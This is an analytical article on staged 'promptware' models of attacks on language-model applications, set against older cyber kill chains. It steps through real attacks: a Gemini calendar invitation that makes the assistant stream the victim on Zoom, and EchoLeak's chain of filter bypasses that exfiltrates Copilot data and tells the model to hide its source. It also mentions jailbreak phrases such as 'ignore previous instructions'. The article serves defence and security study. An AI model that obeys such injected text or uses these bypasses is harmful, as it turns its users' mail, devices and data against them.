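# Promptware kill chains: staged models of attacks on language-model applications

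## Prompt injection and the two frameworks the stages come from

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker inserts instructions into the text the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the software's developer or user. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. At first most people saw it as a way to make a chatbot give answers its operator had not intended. Injected instructions could do much more once companies connected models to mailboxes and files, and since 2025 security analysts have described such attacks as sequences of stages. This kind of description is called a kill chain, and a defender may try to break the chain at any stage. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest one for language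 models and uses the word "promptware" for prompts engineered to behave like malware. Much of its vocabulary matches that of two older frameworks for attacks on ordinary computer networks, the intrusion kill chain that Lockheed Martin published in 2011 and a catalogue of attacker behaviour called MITRE ATT&CK.

### An assistant that reads email

An assistant that can read its owner's email and send replies is a language-model application, which is software that passes text to a model and acts on the output. When the owner asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the application first assembles one long text for the model. The text begins with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), which describe the assistant's job and its limits. A description of the tools comes next. Tools are functions the application can run when the model's output calls for them; here one searches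 the mailbox and another sends a message. The owner's request follows. The context window is all the text that the model processes at one time.

The model only returns text, so it cannot open a mailbox by itself. When that text has the agreed form of a tool call, the application runs the function, adds the result to the context window and passes the whole context back to the model. Summarizing new messages may take several rounds, one to list them and more to fetch them. The application sends email the same way, and it will run any send call the model outputs unless the developer has built in a check that stops it.

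Two other stores feed the context window. In retrieval, the application searches a collection of documents, such as the owner's old correspondence, and copies in the passages that look relevant to the request. Memory consists of notes that the application saves in one session and loads into later ones, for example that the owner likes short replies or that Maria is the accountant. The model itself keeps nothing between sessions, so anything it appears to remember is text that the application stored and added back to the context window.

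Now suppose that one of the morning's messages comes from a stranger and contains a paragraph telling the assistant to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. The application fetches this message like any other, and the paragraph enters the context window along with the owner's request. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay by Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) that shares its title with the longer paper, explains why this is hard to prevent. A model takes in system commands, emails and retrieved documents as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text, and nothing in its architecture marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight, and the training often works, so the essay goes too far when it says that an instruction hidden in a document has the same authority as a system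 command. The longer paper, by Brodt and colleagues, makes the more careful claim that models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. That unreliability is enough for an attacker who can send a thousand emails, because only one has to work.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in that both result from a failure to keep code apart from data. A web form that pastes a visitor's typing straight into a database command lets the visitor add commands. Database programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. Current language models have no equivalent, because their instructions and their data are both ordinary language. Brodt and colleagues observe that the damage from SQL injection typically stays within the database, while an injected prompt can reach whatever the application has permission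 to use.

The stranger's email is an indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in content that the application reads and the application's user is the victim. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. The direct form appeared in 2022 and the indirect form in 2023. Indirect injection scales better because a single poisoned web page can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

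Jailbreaking means making a model do something it was trained or instructed to refuse. People often use the word interchangeably with prompt injection, but injection only puts text into the context window. The injected text needs a jailbreak if the model would otherwise refuse to follow it. Forwarding mail is part of the assistant's normal job, so the stranger's paragraph may work without one.

### The Lockheed Martin intrusion kill chain

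Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, who worked at the US defence contractor Lockheed Martin, wrote *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011) about advanced persistent threats, which are well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal economic, proprietary or national security information and come back after each failure. They argued that ordinary incident response worked badly against such groups because it started only after a break-in and assumed that a fixable flaw was to blame. They took the idea of a kill chain from US military targeting doctrine, where the steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and a failure at any step interrupts the whole process.

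Their version has seven stages. An email that the company's incident response team caught on 3 March 2009 illustrates all but the last.

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets. The email went to just five people and carried a nomination form copied from the website of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics.
2. Weaponization: the attacker joins an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) to a remote-access program and packs both into a deliverable file. Here it was a PDF with an encrypted installer and the genuine form inside.
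3. Delivery: the file travels to the target, in this case from a Yahoo account under the name of someone who really worked at the institute.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs. Opening the PDF would have triggered a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that Adobe had documented on 19 February and did not patch until 10 March.
5. Installation: a backdoor on the machine lets the attacker maintain access. The installer would have placed one in the Internet Explorer folder.
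6. Command and control: the compromised machine contacts a server that the attacker runs, and a human operator takes over from there. This backdoor would have sent its signals as valid web requests.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder finally does what they came to do, typically copying data out. The defenders had stopped the attack, so the analysts had nothing to enter here.

Neither persistence nor lateral movement is a stage in this list. In the paper, persistence is the purpose of installation, and lateral movement (the spread from one compromised machine to others) is one thing an intruder might do in the seventh stage.

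The paper's best-known claim is that a single mitigation anywhere breaks the chain. Hutchins and colleagues put this in words, but the reasoning is that of a product. If an attempt succeeds only when every stage succeeds, its chance of success is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_7$$

where each $p$ is the chance of getting through one stage, given that the attacker got through the stages before it. Bring any factor to zero and the product is zero. Imperfect defenses also add up: an attacker who gets through each stage nine times in ten completes all seven a little less than half the time. All of this depends on every stage being necessary. If the attacker can leave a stage out, blocking that stage stops nobody.

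The paper sets the seven stages against six kinds of response (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy) and treats a fuller matrix as a more resilient defense, because intruders who change one part of their method tend to reuse the rest. It does not recommend relying on one barrier, though readers sometimes take the claim that way. In the March 2009 case, a second email arrived on 4 March, disguised as news of a missile defense conference, with the same sender, exploit and installer as the first. The third, on 23 March, had a new sender and new recipients, and its PowerPoint attachment exploited a flaw that Microsoft did not yet know about and would not patch until 12 May. A defense aimed at the exploit would have missed it. But the attackers connected to their webmail from the same network address as on 4 March, encrypted the payload with the same algorithm and included the same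 backdoor, and the team blocked the email at delivery. The case is a persuasive demonstration of the method but weak evidence of how often it succeeds, because it covers only three attempts by one adversary on one company and was picked by that company's own analysts.

None of the three attempts reached the seventh stage, where later critics found the model weakest. Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, pointed out that the first six stages all concern getting in, which takes relatively little time, while the seventh covers months of work and thousands of small steps inside the network. He also objected that the chain assumes malware, since an employee who abuses their own access installs nothing, and neither does an outsider who logs in through a remote-access service. Finally, he thought the first three stages had little practical use because they happen where the defender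 cannot act.

The last objection is only partly right, because Lockheed Martin's team could not prevent weaponization but could recognise the traces it left in the next email. The other two objections are sound. Engel had a commercial interest in his remedy, which was to look for attackers who are already inside, because his company LightCyber worked in behavioural analytics. But the original paper does have the gap he described. The objection about malware also applies directly to the email assistant. The stranger's paragraph contains no exploit code in the 2011 sense and installs no program on any machine, so an analyst using the original chain would have to leave stages four and five blank or redefine them.

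Patrick Reidy had raised the problem with insiders earlier, in a talk on insider threats at the FBI at the 2013 Black Hat security conference. He said the chain was excellent for external attacks but did not quite work for insiders, as quoted in *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency* (Malone, 2016). The fixed order also drew criticism, because attackers do not always follow every stage, as Microsoft notes in its overview of the model. This weakens the single-mitigation claim more than the complaint about malware does, because a defender can rename a stage that fits badly but gains nothing by guarding one that the attacker skips.

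### MITRE ATT&CK and the Unified Kill Chain

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began ATT&CK in 2013 for a research project on detecting intruders already inside a Windows network. This is the part of an attack that the Lockheed Martin chain covers in the least detail. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, ATT&CK draws mainly on publicly available threat intelligence and incident reports. ATT&CK is a matrix in which each column is a tactic, meaning the attacker's purpose at a given moment, and the entries under it are techniques for achieving that purpose. For instance, credential access is a tactic, dumping stored credentials from a computer is a technique that serves it, and dumping them from one particular store in Windows is a sub-technique.

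According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the part of ATT&CK that covers business networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, including new techniques that involve AI. Texts written before April 2026 usually list 14 tactics, because MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment that month. MITRE also maintains a separate knowledge base, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems.

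MITRE explains that ATT&CK's tactics have no order, although its columns list reconnaissance first and impact last. It adds that a single intrusion may not include every tactic, since an attacker's goals change as the operation goes on. An intruder might secure a foothold on one machine, steal a password, move to a second machine and secure a foothold there as well, going through persistence twice. In ATT&CK, stopping one tactic therefore does not necessarily stop the attack. MITRE regards the two frameworks as complementary, with the Lockheed Martin chain giving the broad phases in order and ATT&CK describing behaviour in more detail.

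One response to the criticisms was to merge the two frameworks. Pols developed the Unified Kill Chain in 2017 with the security company Fox-IT, as part of a master's thesis at Leiden University titled *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*. It arranges 18 phases in order and covers activity both outside and inside the defended network, so the work Engel found crammed into one final stage gets its own phases. It answers the criticism about order less completely. Some phases may not occur in a given attack, so a defender who plans to break the chain at one of them may find that the attacker skipped it.

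### Where the promptware stage names come from

The promptware kill chain also combines the two frameworks. The table compares only the names of the stages, and a stage may work differently inside a language-model application even if it has the same name.

| Promptware stage | Lockheed Martin stage of that name | ATT&CK tactic of that name |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | None | Yes |
| Privilege escalation | None | Yes |
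| Reconnaissance | Yes | Yes |
| Persistence | None (the purpose of installation) | Yes |
| Command and control | Yes | Yes |
| Lateral movement | None (a possible action on objectives) | Yes |
| Actions on objective | Yes | None (nearest: collection, exfiltration, impact) |

Four of the promptware chain's seven stage names are ATT&CK tactics that Lockheed Martin never listed as stages, and only "actions on objective" belongs to the 2011 chain alone. The promptware chain omits weaponization, delivery, exploitation and installation, the stages that describe building a malicious file and getting it to run. It mainly keeps the form of Lockheed Martin's model, a numbered sequence that a defender can hope to interrupt. It therefore puts in order several tactics that MITRE deliberately left unordered, but this does not make any of them necessary to an attack. Brodt and colleagues accept this, writing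 that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry out several at once, and they offer the chain as a tool for structured thinking. The original guarantee that one mitigation defeats the attacker therefore holds only for stages that a given attack needs.

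## The promptware model and one attack followed through it

### The word "promptware"

Before the kill chain was proposed, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) used the name "PromptWare" in *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm* for an attack that turns a model against the application it is supposed to serve. They accepted that a jailbroken chatbot poses no real threat to people who only talk to it. A model inside an application can do more damage because its output determines which functions run. The paper's first attack targeted applications in which the model plans a series of steps and calls functions to carry them out, and the attacker's input forced the sequence of steps the attacker wanted. In another demonstration, a prompt led a shopping chatbot to change tables in the shop's database, which could have given the attacker unauthorized discounts.

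In 2024, promptware came from the application's own user and began with a jailbreak. By August 2025, the term had a wider meaning. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) described promptware as prompts engineered to behave like malware. Its attacks used indirect injection, so the user was now the victim. The team gave a talk with the same title at the DEF CON hacker conference that month. The definition in the talk's abstract (DEF CON, 2025) covers text, images and audio and does not mention jailbreaking.

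The 2026 definition, from Brodt and colleagues, is broader still. It defines promptware as any input, in any medium, that someone gives to a language-model application in order to exploit the model and trigger malicious activity through the application's permissions. It excludes memory-corruption exploits, even in the same software. For example, an image file that overflows a buffer in an AI assistant's image decoder is an ordinary exploit, while an image containing written instructions that the model reads and follows is promptware.

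The definition sets no minimum number of stages, so a single sentence that makes an assistant forward one email would count as promptware. Almost every malicious prompt injection is therefore also promptware. The main difference is that "injection" refers to how the text gets in, while "promptware" covers the text and everything it causes.

In January 2026, Brodt and colleagues called promptware a distinct class of malware. In the abstract of the February version, they instead call it a class of "malware execution mechanism", and the title now refers to malware delivery. The later wording is better because a conventional malicious program consists of instructions that a processor carries out exactly, whereas a malicious prompt does nothing until a model interprets it, and the model may not follow it.

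### The comparison with older injection attacks

The argument for a new term is that "prompt injection" now covers attacks that differ greatly after the first step. Comparing prompt injection with SQL injection adds to the confusion, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has called the comparison a serious mistake. Brodt and colleagues also compare prompt injection with two other attacks. In operating-system command injection, an application inserts a visitor's input into a command for the server, and the visitor adds commands of their own. In script injection, usually called cross-site scripting, an attacker puts code into a web page and other visitors' browsers run it. They conclude that prompt injection most closely resembles script injection.

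The table gives the usual case of each attack.

| Attack | What interprets the attacker's text | What the attacker can reach | How developers keep data from running as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | The database | The contents of the database | They send the command and the data separately |
| Command injection | The server's command shell | The server, with the application's rights | They start the program directly and pass the input as an argument |
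| Script injection | The visitor's browser | The visitor's account and data on that site | They encode special characters, so that the browser displays the text |
| Prompt injection | The language model | Anything the application's tools and permissions allow | No reliable method exists |

Script injection and indirect prompt injection both arrive in content that the victim had reason to open, and both act with the victim's permissions. An injected script can also stay on a site and run for each visitor, much as a poisoned document takes effect each time an application retrieves it.

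The cases that Brodt and colleagues cite show how varied the results of script injection can be. In 2005 the Samy worm copied itself from profile to profile on the social network MySpace. In 2018 attackers put a script on British Airways' payment page and collected customers' card details. In 2021 thieves added a script to the website of BadgerDAO, a cryptocurrency platform, and took $120 million from its users. Security analysts have separate names for a worm and a card skimmer, and use "script injection" only for the way the code reached the page. The term "promptware" makes the same distinction possible for attacks on language models.

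The analogy does not extend to prevention. A browser follows a formal grammar in which a few characters mark the start of code, so a careful developer can neutralise them. Ordinary language has no such characters, so a developer who wanted to remove everything that might work as an instruction would have to remove most of the email.

### From five stages to seven

Brodt and colleagues published the chain with five stages on 14 January 2026 and with seven on 10 February.

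| Stage | What happens | In the January version? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instructions enter the context window through direct or indirect prompt injection. | Yes |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse. | Yes |
| Reconnaissance | The model reveals which data, tools and connected services it can reach. | No |
| Persistence | The instructions stay in memory or in stored data and can act again later. | Yes |
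| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from a source that the attacker controls. | As a form of persistence |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications, devices or users. | Yes |
| Actions on objective | The attacker causes the intended harm, such as data theft, fraud or code execution. | Yes |

The February version adds a reconnaissance stage and separates command and control from persistence. The January version had described command and control as the most advanced form of persistence. Separating them makes sense because an instruction can persist without any contact with the attacker. For example, an attacker might plant a note in an assistant's memory telling it always to recommend a certain investment. That note would still work if the developer stopped the assistant from fetching web pages, but a note telling the assistant to check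 a page for new orders would not. The two versions also count the stages of some incidents differently.

The model's sequence is less strict than its numbering suggests. Reconnaissance is optional. Command and control is also optional, but it requires persistence, because something has to make the language model go back for more instructions. Evasion, meaning anything that hides the attack from filters or from the user, has no number because it can occur at every stage. Attackers can also skip or merge stages, so Brodt and colleagues say the framework is "not a rigid taxonomy".

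The January version is inconsistent about privilege escalation (jailbreaking). In one passage, a successful jailbreak is the key to persistence, lateral movement and the attacker's final goals. In another, initial access is enough if the injected instructions ask for something the model would do anyway. The second statement is accurate, and it applies to persistence as well as to forwarding mail, because an assistant may save a note in its memory without being jailbroken.

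The chain is therefore closest to a checklist with a few dependencies. An attack has to get its text into the context window and do some harm, but the stages it needs in between depend on the application. This makes the chain more useful for checking whether an assistant has a memory that an attacker could write to, or a tool that could spread the attack elsewhere, than for predicting what an attacker will do next.

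### A calendar invitation that starts a video call

Brodt and colleagues use an attack from *Invitation Is All You Need!* as their leading example. The victim asks Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming meetings, thanks it for the answer, and soon appears on live video in a stranger's Zoom meeting. Nassi and colleagues carried out the attack on their own accounts in early 2025, without inside access to Gemini or special equipment.

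**Initial access.** The attacker sends the victim a Google Calendar invitation whose title contains instructions for Gemini. To do this, the attacker needs only the victim's email address. Whether the invitation appears in the calendar automatically depends on a setting, and Nassi and colleagues assume that most people have never tightened it. They add that a stricter setting would not always help, because the attacker may already be a known contact, such as a jealous spouse or a former friend. The instructions have no effect until the victim asks Gemini about the week's events. Gemini then looks up the calendar, and the title enters its context window. Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if the victim does nothing and "one-click" if the victim must act. Nassi and colleagues call theirs "1/2-click" because it relies on a question that people ask every day.

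**Privilege escalation.** Google designed Gemini to keep a problem in one part from spreading to the others. A central model, the orchestrator, talks to the user and assigns tasks to agents, smaller components with their own tools. One agent reads the calendar, another controls smart-home devices, and a third, the Utilities agent, opens apps on the phone. Only the orchestrator may start an agent. Each agent's context is private, and the orchestrator receives only the agent's output. But when the calendar agent works correctly, its output is the list of events, including their titles, so the attacker's text reaches the orchestrator.

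An instruction to open Zoom at once might still have failed, because developers of such assistants had begun to limit how many agents could run in a single inference (one pass of the model over its context window) if that inference brought in untrusted data. The attack avoids this limit with a technique called delayed tool invocation. The title contains an instruction for Gemini to wait until the user types a common word such as "thanks" before opening Zoom. Gemini lists the meetings as usual. When the user thanks it, a new inference begins. The limit does not apply because this inference involves no calendar lookup, but the title is still in the context window as part of the earlier conversation. The condition is now met, so the orchestrator calls the Utilities agent.

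The delay also makes the attack look like something the user wanted, since the tool call comes straight after the user's message. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already used this technique to plant false information in Gemini's long-term memory.

Brodt and colleagues have given two accounts of what counts as privilege escalation here. The January version lists the delayed tool invocation, while the February version lists the part of the title that prompts Gemini to act as an agent for opening links. The January account is more convincing. Opening a link is a normal service that Gemini provides, so the model's safety training was hardly an obstacle. The attacker had to get past a limit built into the application, and did so by delaying the tool invocation.

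The reconnaissance stage is absent from this attack. The attacker already knew which tools Gemini had and wrote the Zoom link into the title, so the attack did not need the model to look up either. Anyone with their own account can learn what tools a mass-market assistant has before an attack begins.

**Persistence.** The invitation stays in the calendar and may act again whenever Gemini reads that week's events, so Brodt and colleagues classify the attack as retrieval-dependent persistence. However, the attack did not need persistence to work the first time. Nassi and colleagues class the Zoom case as automatic app invocation, which starts from short-term context poisoning. They describe such poisoning as transient and intended for a single malicious action, and they have a separate category for attacks on long-term memory. The invitation's title only had to stay in Gemini's context from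 the user's question until the user said thanks. Deleting the invitation right after Gemini first read it would have prevented a repeat but not the first attack.

The attack also had no **command and control** stage. The attacker chose the victim and the outcome in advance, and the text in the invitation's title could not retrieve new instructions. Sending another invitation would have been a new attack.

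**Lateral movement.** The attack moved from the calendar to a separate application when Gemini's Utilities agent opened the Zoom link. Zoom already had permission to use the phone's camera. Nassi and colleagues call this on-device lateral movement, in contrast to a worm that spreads from one person's assistant to another's. On-device movement works only on Android, where the operating system lets the assistant launch other apps.

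**Actions on objective.** Zoom joined the attacker's meeting and streamed video of the victim. By outcome, Brodt and colleagues class the attack as spyware.

The attack thus has five of the seven stages, or four on a stricter reading, since persistence made no difference to the result. In January, when the chain had only five stages, Brodt and colleagues could present the attack as a demonstration of the complete kill chain. In February they still introduced it as proof that the chain "was already demonstrated", and then noted the two missing stages.

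### Fourteen scenarios and a risk score

The Zoom attack is one of 14 scenarios that Nassi and colleagues describe for Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant. They sort the scenarios into five classes by how far each attack reaches beyond the text that started it.

- Short-term context poisoning changes what the assistant says in the current session. Gemini read abuse aloud to the user in one demonstration and promoted a crowdfunding project in another. Phishing is the third scenario in this class.
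- Long-term memory poisoning changes what the assistant says in later sessions as well, for instance to spread disinformation.
- Tool misuse turns an agent's own tools against the user. The calendar agent deleted a random event, and it also added events.
- Automatic agent invocation uses one agent to set off another. An invitation led the smart-home agent to open the windows, switch on the boiler or turn on the lights.
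- Automatic app invocation reaches other apps on the phone. Besides starting Zoom, the researchers downloaded a file to the phone, estimated the user's location from the network address of a web request, and sent out meeting titles and email data by having the browser open a web address that contained them. A worm is the last scenario.

Nassi and colleagues carried out 11 of the 14 attacks on a commercial product, which is a strong result, but they say they demonstrated all 14. The other three are arguments or borrowed results. They infer phishing from the crowdfunding case, since a link to a fake login page would work the same way. For disinformation, they rely on Rehberger's earlier work. The worm is a proposal to combine data theft with new emails to the victim's contacts. They do not report how often each of the 11 attacks worked, so the study shows that the attacks were possible but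 gives little evidence of how reliable they were.

For the risk scores they adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. Each scenario gets an impact rating, from negligible to critical, equal to the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 (hard for the attacker) to 3 (easy). The attacks need an ordinary laptop (3), the skills of a computer science graduate (2), no special timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a routine action by the user (2):

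$$L = \frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5$$

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as very likely. Phishing scores lower, at about 2.2, because the victim also has to enter their details on the fake page. A matrix then combines likelihood with impact.

| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Video streaming, opening windows, stealing emails, worm |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Abusive content, boiler, lights, location |
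| Medium | Spam, deleting events, downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

Nassi and colleagues state that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, although the figure is 71% (10 of the 14 threats) on their own list. That difference is trivial, but the critical ratings deserve more caution. The worm was not tested, and the email demonstration sent out only the subject line of one message, so the email rating describes what an attacker might do by the same route. The ratings for opening windows and streaming video have better support because the researchers did both, although the window attack requires a victim whose windows are connected to Google Home.

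The team then estimated what would remain of the risk if Google isolated the agents from one another, limited how many could run in succession, checked inputs and outputs with fixed rules, and asked the user to confirm actions that followed from outside data. They also proposed running each request twice, with and without the outside data, and asking for confirmation if the resulting actions differed. They judged that an attacker would then need a doctorate-level understanding of AI, a cluster of graphics processors, knowledge of how the safeguards worked and several months of preparation. The likelihood score falls to

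$$L = \frac{1+1+3+0+0+2}{6} \approx 1.17$$

which is "unlikely", and no scenario remains above medium risk.

One more point on any factor would raise the score to 1.33, past the 1.2 boundary between "unlikely" and "moderately likely". In the team's matrix, that would return video streaming and email theft to high risk. Such a change is plausible. For instance, a skilled graduate might be able to do what the team thought required a doctorate. The researchers based the scores on their judgement of what a successful attacker would need, and did not test the safeguards.

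The researchers had reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy fixes, met the team by video on 6 March and supplied a statement for the paper on 26 June. According to the statement, Google extended user confirmations to sensitive operations such as controlling devices or acting across applications, improved its detection of suspicious links and added classifiers that filter out malicious instructions. Google's engineers reran the original prompts and many variations and found the defenses robust. The company deployed the defenses to all users before the team published.

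In its statement, Google describes the techniques as "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with the videos the researchers had sent. It also thanks them for helping to "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". Google's changes probably stopped the published prompts, since its engineers tested those. It is less certain how well the changes work against new wording, because Google did the testing internally and Nassi and colleagues do not report repeating their attacks afterwards.

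## Initial access and privilege escalation

### From planting the text to the context window

Brodt and colleagues define initial access as the stage that begins when the attacker acts to plant text, for instance by altering a website or sending an email, and ends once the application has added that text to the model's context. In the Gemini attack, the calendar invitation had no effect until its title reached the context window, which completed this stage. Initial access also includes whatever the attacker does to get the text past filters that screen incoming content. The model's response to the text belongs to later stages.

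Any content that the application reads can carry an attacker's instructions. Email suits an attacker targeting a particular victim, because most mailboxes accept messages from strangers. A web page can reach people the attacker doesn't know. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, about one in every 100,000, and a Google measurement in which malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Shared documents, source code and support tickets work too, and researchers have used a company's sales enquiry form.

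Attackers often hide the text from both people and filters. They can write it in a colour close to the background, or in Unicode characters that the model reads but the application does not display. To get past a filter that looks for suspicious wording, they can encode the text or draw its letters as ASCII art.

A developer who screens only text will miss instructions carried in images and audio. An image may contain written words, and a recording may contain spoken ones. An attacker can also make small changes to the pixels or sound that alter the model's output, although a person would find nothing in them to read or hear. Some of the researchers whom Brodt and colleagues cite had full access to the model's internals, while others could only send inputs and observe the results.

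### Willingness and authority

In ordinary computing, privilege escalation means gaining rights beyond those a system granted, as when someone with a normal account obtains an administrator's rights. Brodt and colleagues accept that a language model has no such accounts, and they use "privilege" to mean the model's willingness to do things it can do but that its training or system prompt forbids. Jailbreaking counts as escalation because it gets the model to do something it would have refused, even though its tools and access rights stay the same.

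In the earliest jailbreaks, attackers told the model to ignore its previous instructions. In later ones, they asked it to play a character who had no rules. In 2023 researchers found strings of text that worked on several models when added to a forbidden request. Other jailbreaks approached the forbidden subject gradually over a long conversation. Developers make each jailbreak less effective by retraining their models and updating their filters, but attackers keep finding new ones.

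This meaning of privilege fits a user who wants a chatbot to write malware, because the chatbot is able to write it but refuses, and a jailbreak removes the refusal. It does not fit the stranger's email about last month's invoices, which asks for something the assistant does anyway. Brodt and colleagues concede that initial access may be enough for such a request. In that case the attacker skips privilege escalation, and better resistance to jailbreaks would not have protected the invoices.

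In the invoice case, a stranger with no account has still gained the use of the owner's mailbox. A security analyst would normally call that privilege escalation, and it happens as soon as the model follows the email. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this sense. It traces prompt injection to the lack of isolation between inputs with different levels of trust, and says that injection itself leads to privilege escalation.

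Privilege here means the authority to give the application instructions. Damianakis and Psounis compiled a ranking from several vendors' documents. Safety rules from the model's training come first, followed by the platform's system prompt, the developer's instructions and the user's messages. Web pages, retrieved documents and tool results have no authority. An injection makes text from a lower level override instructions from a higher one, while a jailbreak attacks the safety rules at the top. The ranking is not a standard, and vendors disagree about some of the levels.

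### Willison's distinction

In a blog post of 5 March 2024 titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, had already objected to people using the two terms interchangeably. According to his definitions, as reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection is an attack on an application that works by joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by the developer. Jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself. By his test, an attack is not prompt injection if nobody has joined trusted and untrusted text.

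Willisoneparated prompt injection and jailbreaking by what they target, whereas Brodt and colleagues treat them as consecutive steps in one attack. Brodt and colleagues also count breaking a rule in the developer's system prompt as jailbreaking, while Willison counts it as prompt injection. The table applies both schemes to four cases.

| Case | Willison's term | Promptware stages before the harm |
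|---|---|---|
| A user asks a model with no system prompt to play a character who explains bomb-making | Jailbreaking | Initial access and privilege escalation |
| A customer gets a shop's chatbot to recommend a competitor, against the developer's instructions | Prompt injection | Initial access and privilege escalation |
| A stranger's email gets an assistant to forward invoices | Prompt injection | Initial access |
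| A web page uses role-play to make an assistant write malware | Both | Initial access and privilege escalation |

Damianakis and Psounis take nearly the same position as Willison, that jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap but neither contains the other. But Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that MITRE ATLAS and the 2025 list of language-model risks from OWASP, a software-security non-profit, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

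The term "prompt injection" can mislead developers about what to test. Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complained that many people take it to mean tricking a model into doing something embarrassing. A developer who believed this might test an email assistant for rude answers but not check whether a stranger could make it send mail.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights misleads into using its authority on their behalf. The email assistant fits this description closely. It has the owner's authority over the mailbox, and the stranger, who has none, writes a paragraph that gets the assistant to use that authority for the stranger's benefit. The stranger doesn't need to expand the assistant's rights or overcome a refusal.

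The UK's National Cyber Security Centre adopted this account in December 2025. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers should stop treating prompt injection as a kind of code injection. He reasons that language models, unlike databases, have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

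David C advises developers to assume that an attacker can make the model call any tool it has, and to ask what would happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. Ordinary software, rather than another model, should then limit what the application can do. He recommends a rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that an application's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could summarize it but could not send invoices from the user's account, because the stranger has no right to send mail from that account. The rule works even if the injection succeeds, but it also prevents an assistant from reading a message and then acting on it, which is why many people want one. David C accepts that some applications may be a poor use of language models if their owners cannot tolerate the remaining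 risk.

He also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of websites and most developers had left them unprotected. Better practices spread only after a decade of data leaks. Companies are now adding language models to most of their applications, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they don't plan for prompt injection.

The confused deputy problem explains the invoice email better than privilege escalation does. It applies much less well to a user who talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a bomb, because that user is not using anyone else's access.

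### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. According to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and chats. An outsider cannot use Copilot, but the attack required only sending an employee an email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of each step.

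1. Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier that looked for prompt injections. The researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the email resembled office correspondence and the classifier let it through.
2. Copilot's search then had to select the email. Searches of this kind often represent each passage as a point in a mathematical space and choose the points nearest to the question, so one short message would match few questions. The researchers wrote a long email with sections on common office topics, such as leave and staff induction, and repeated the instructions in each one. Questions on many subjects now brought it up.
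3. When an employee asked such a question, the email entered the context window alongside confidential material. Its instructions were to find the most sensitive information there and add it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server.
4. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter recognised only the usual way of writing them. The attack used another standard format, in which the address sits on a separate line. The employee would still have had to click the link.
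5. To avoid the click, the researchers had Copilot produce an image in place of the link. Browsers load images automatically, and the request for this image would carry the data with it.
6. Microsoft's page allowed images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and ran a service that fetches other addresses on request. The image's address pointed to that service, which passed the request and the data on to the attacker.

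The email also included an instruction to its reader never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer did not reveal the source. Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history and files it had retrieved.

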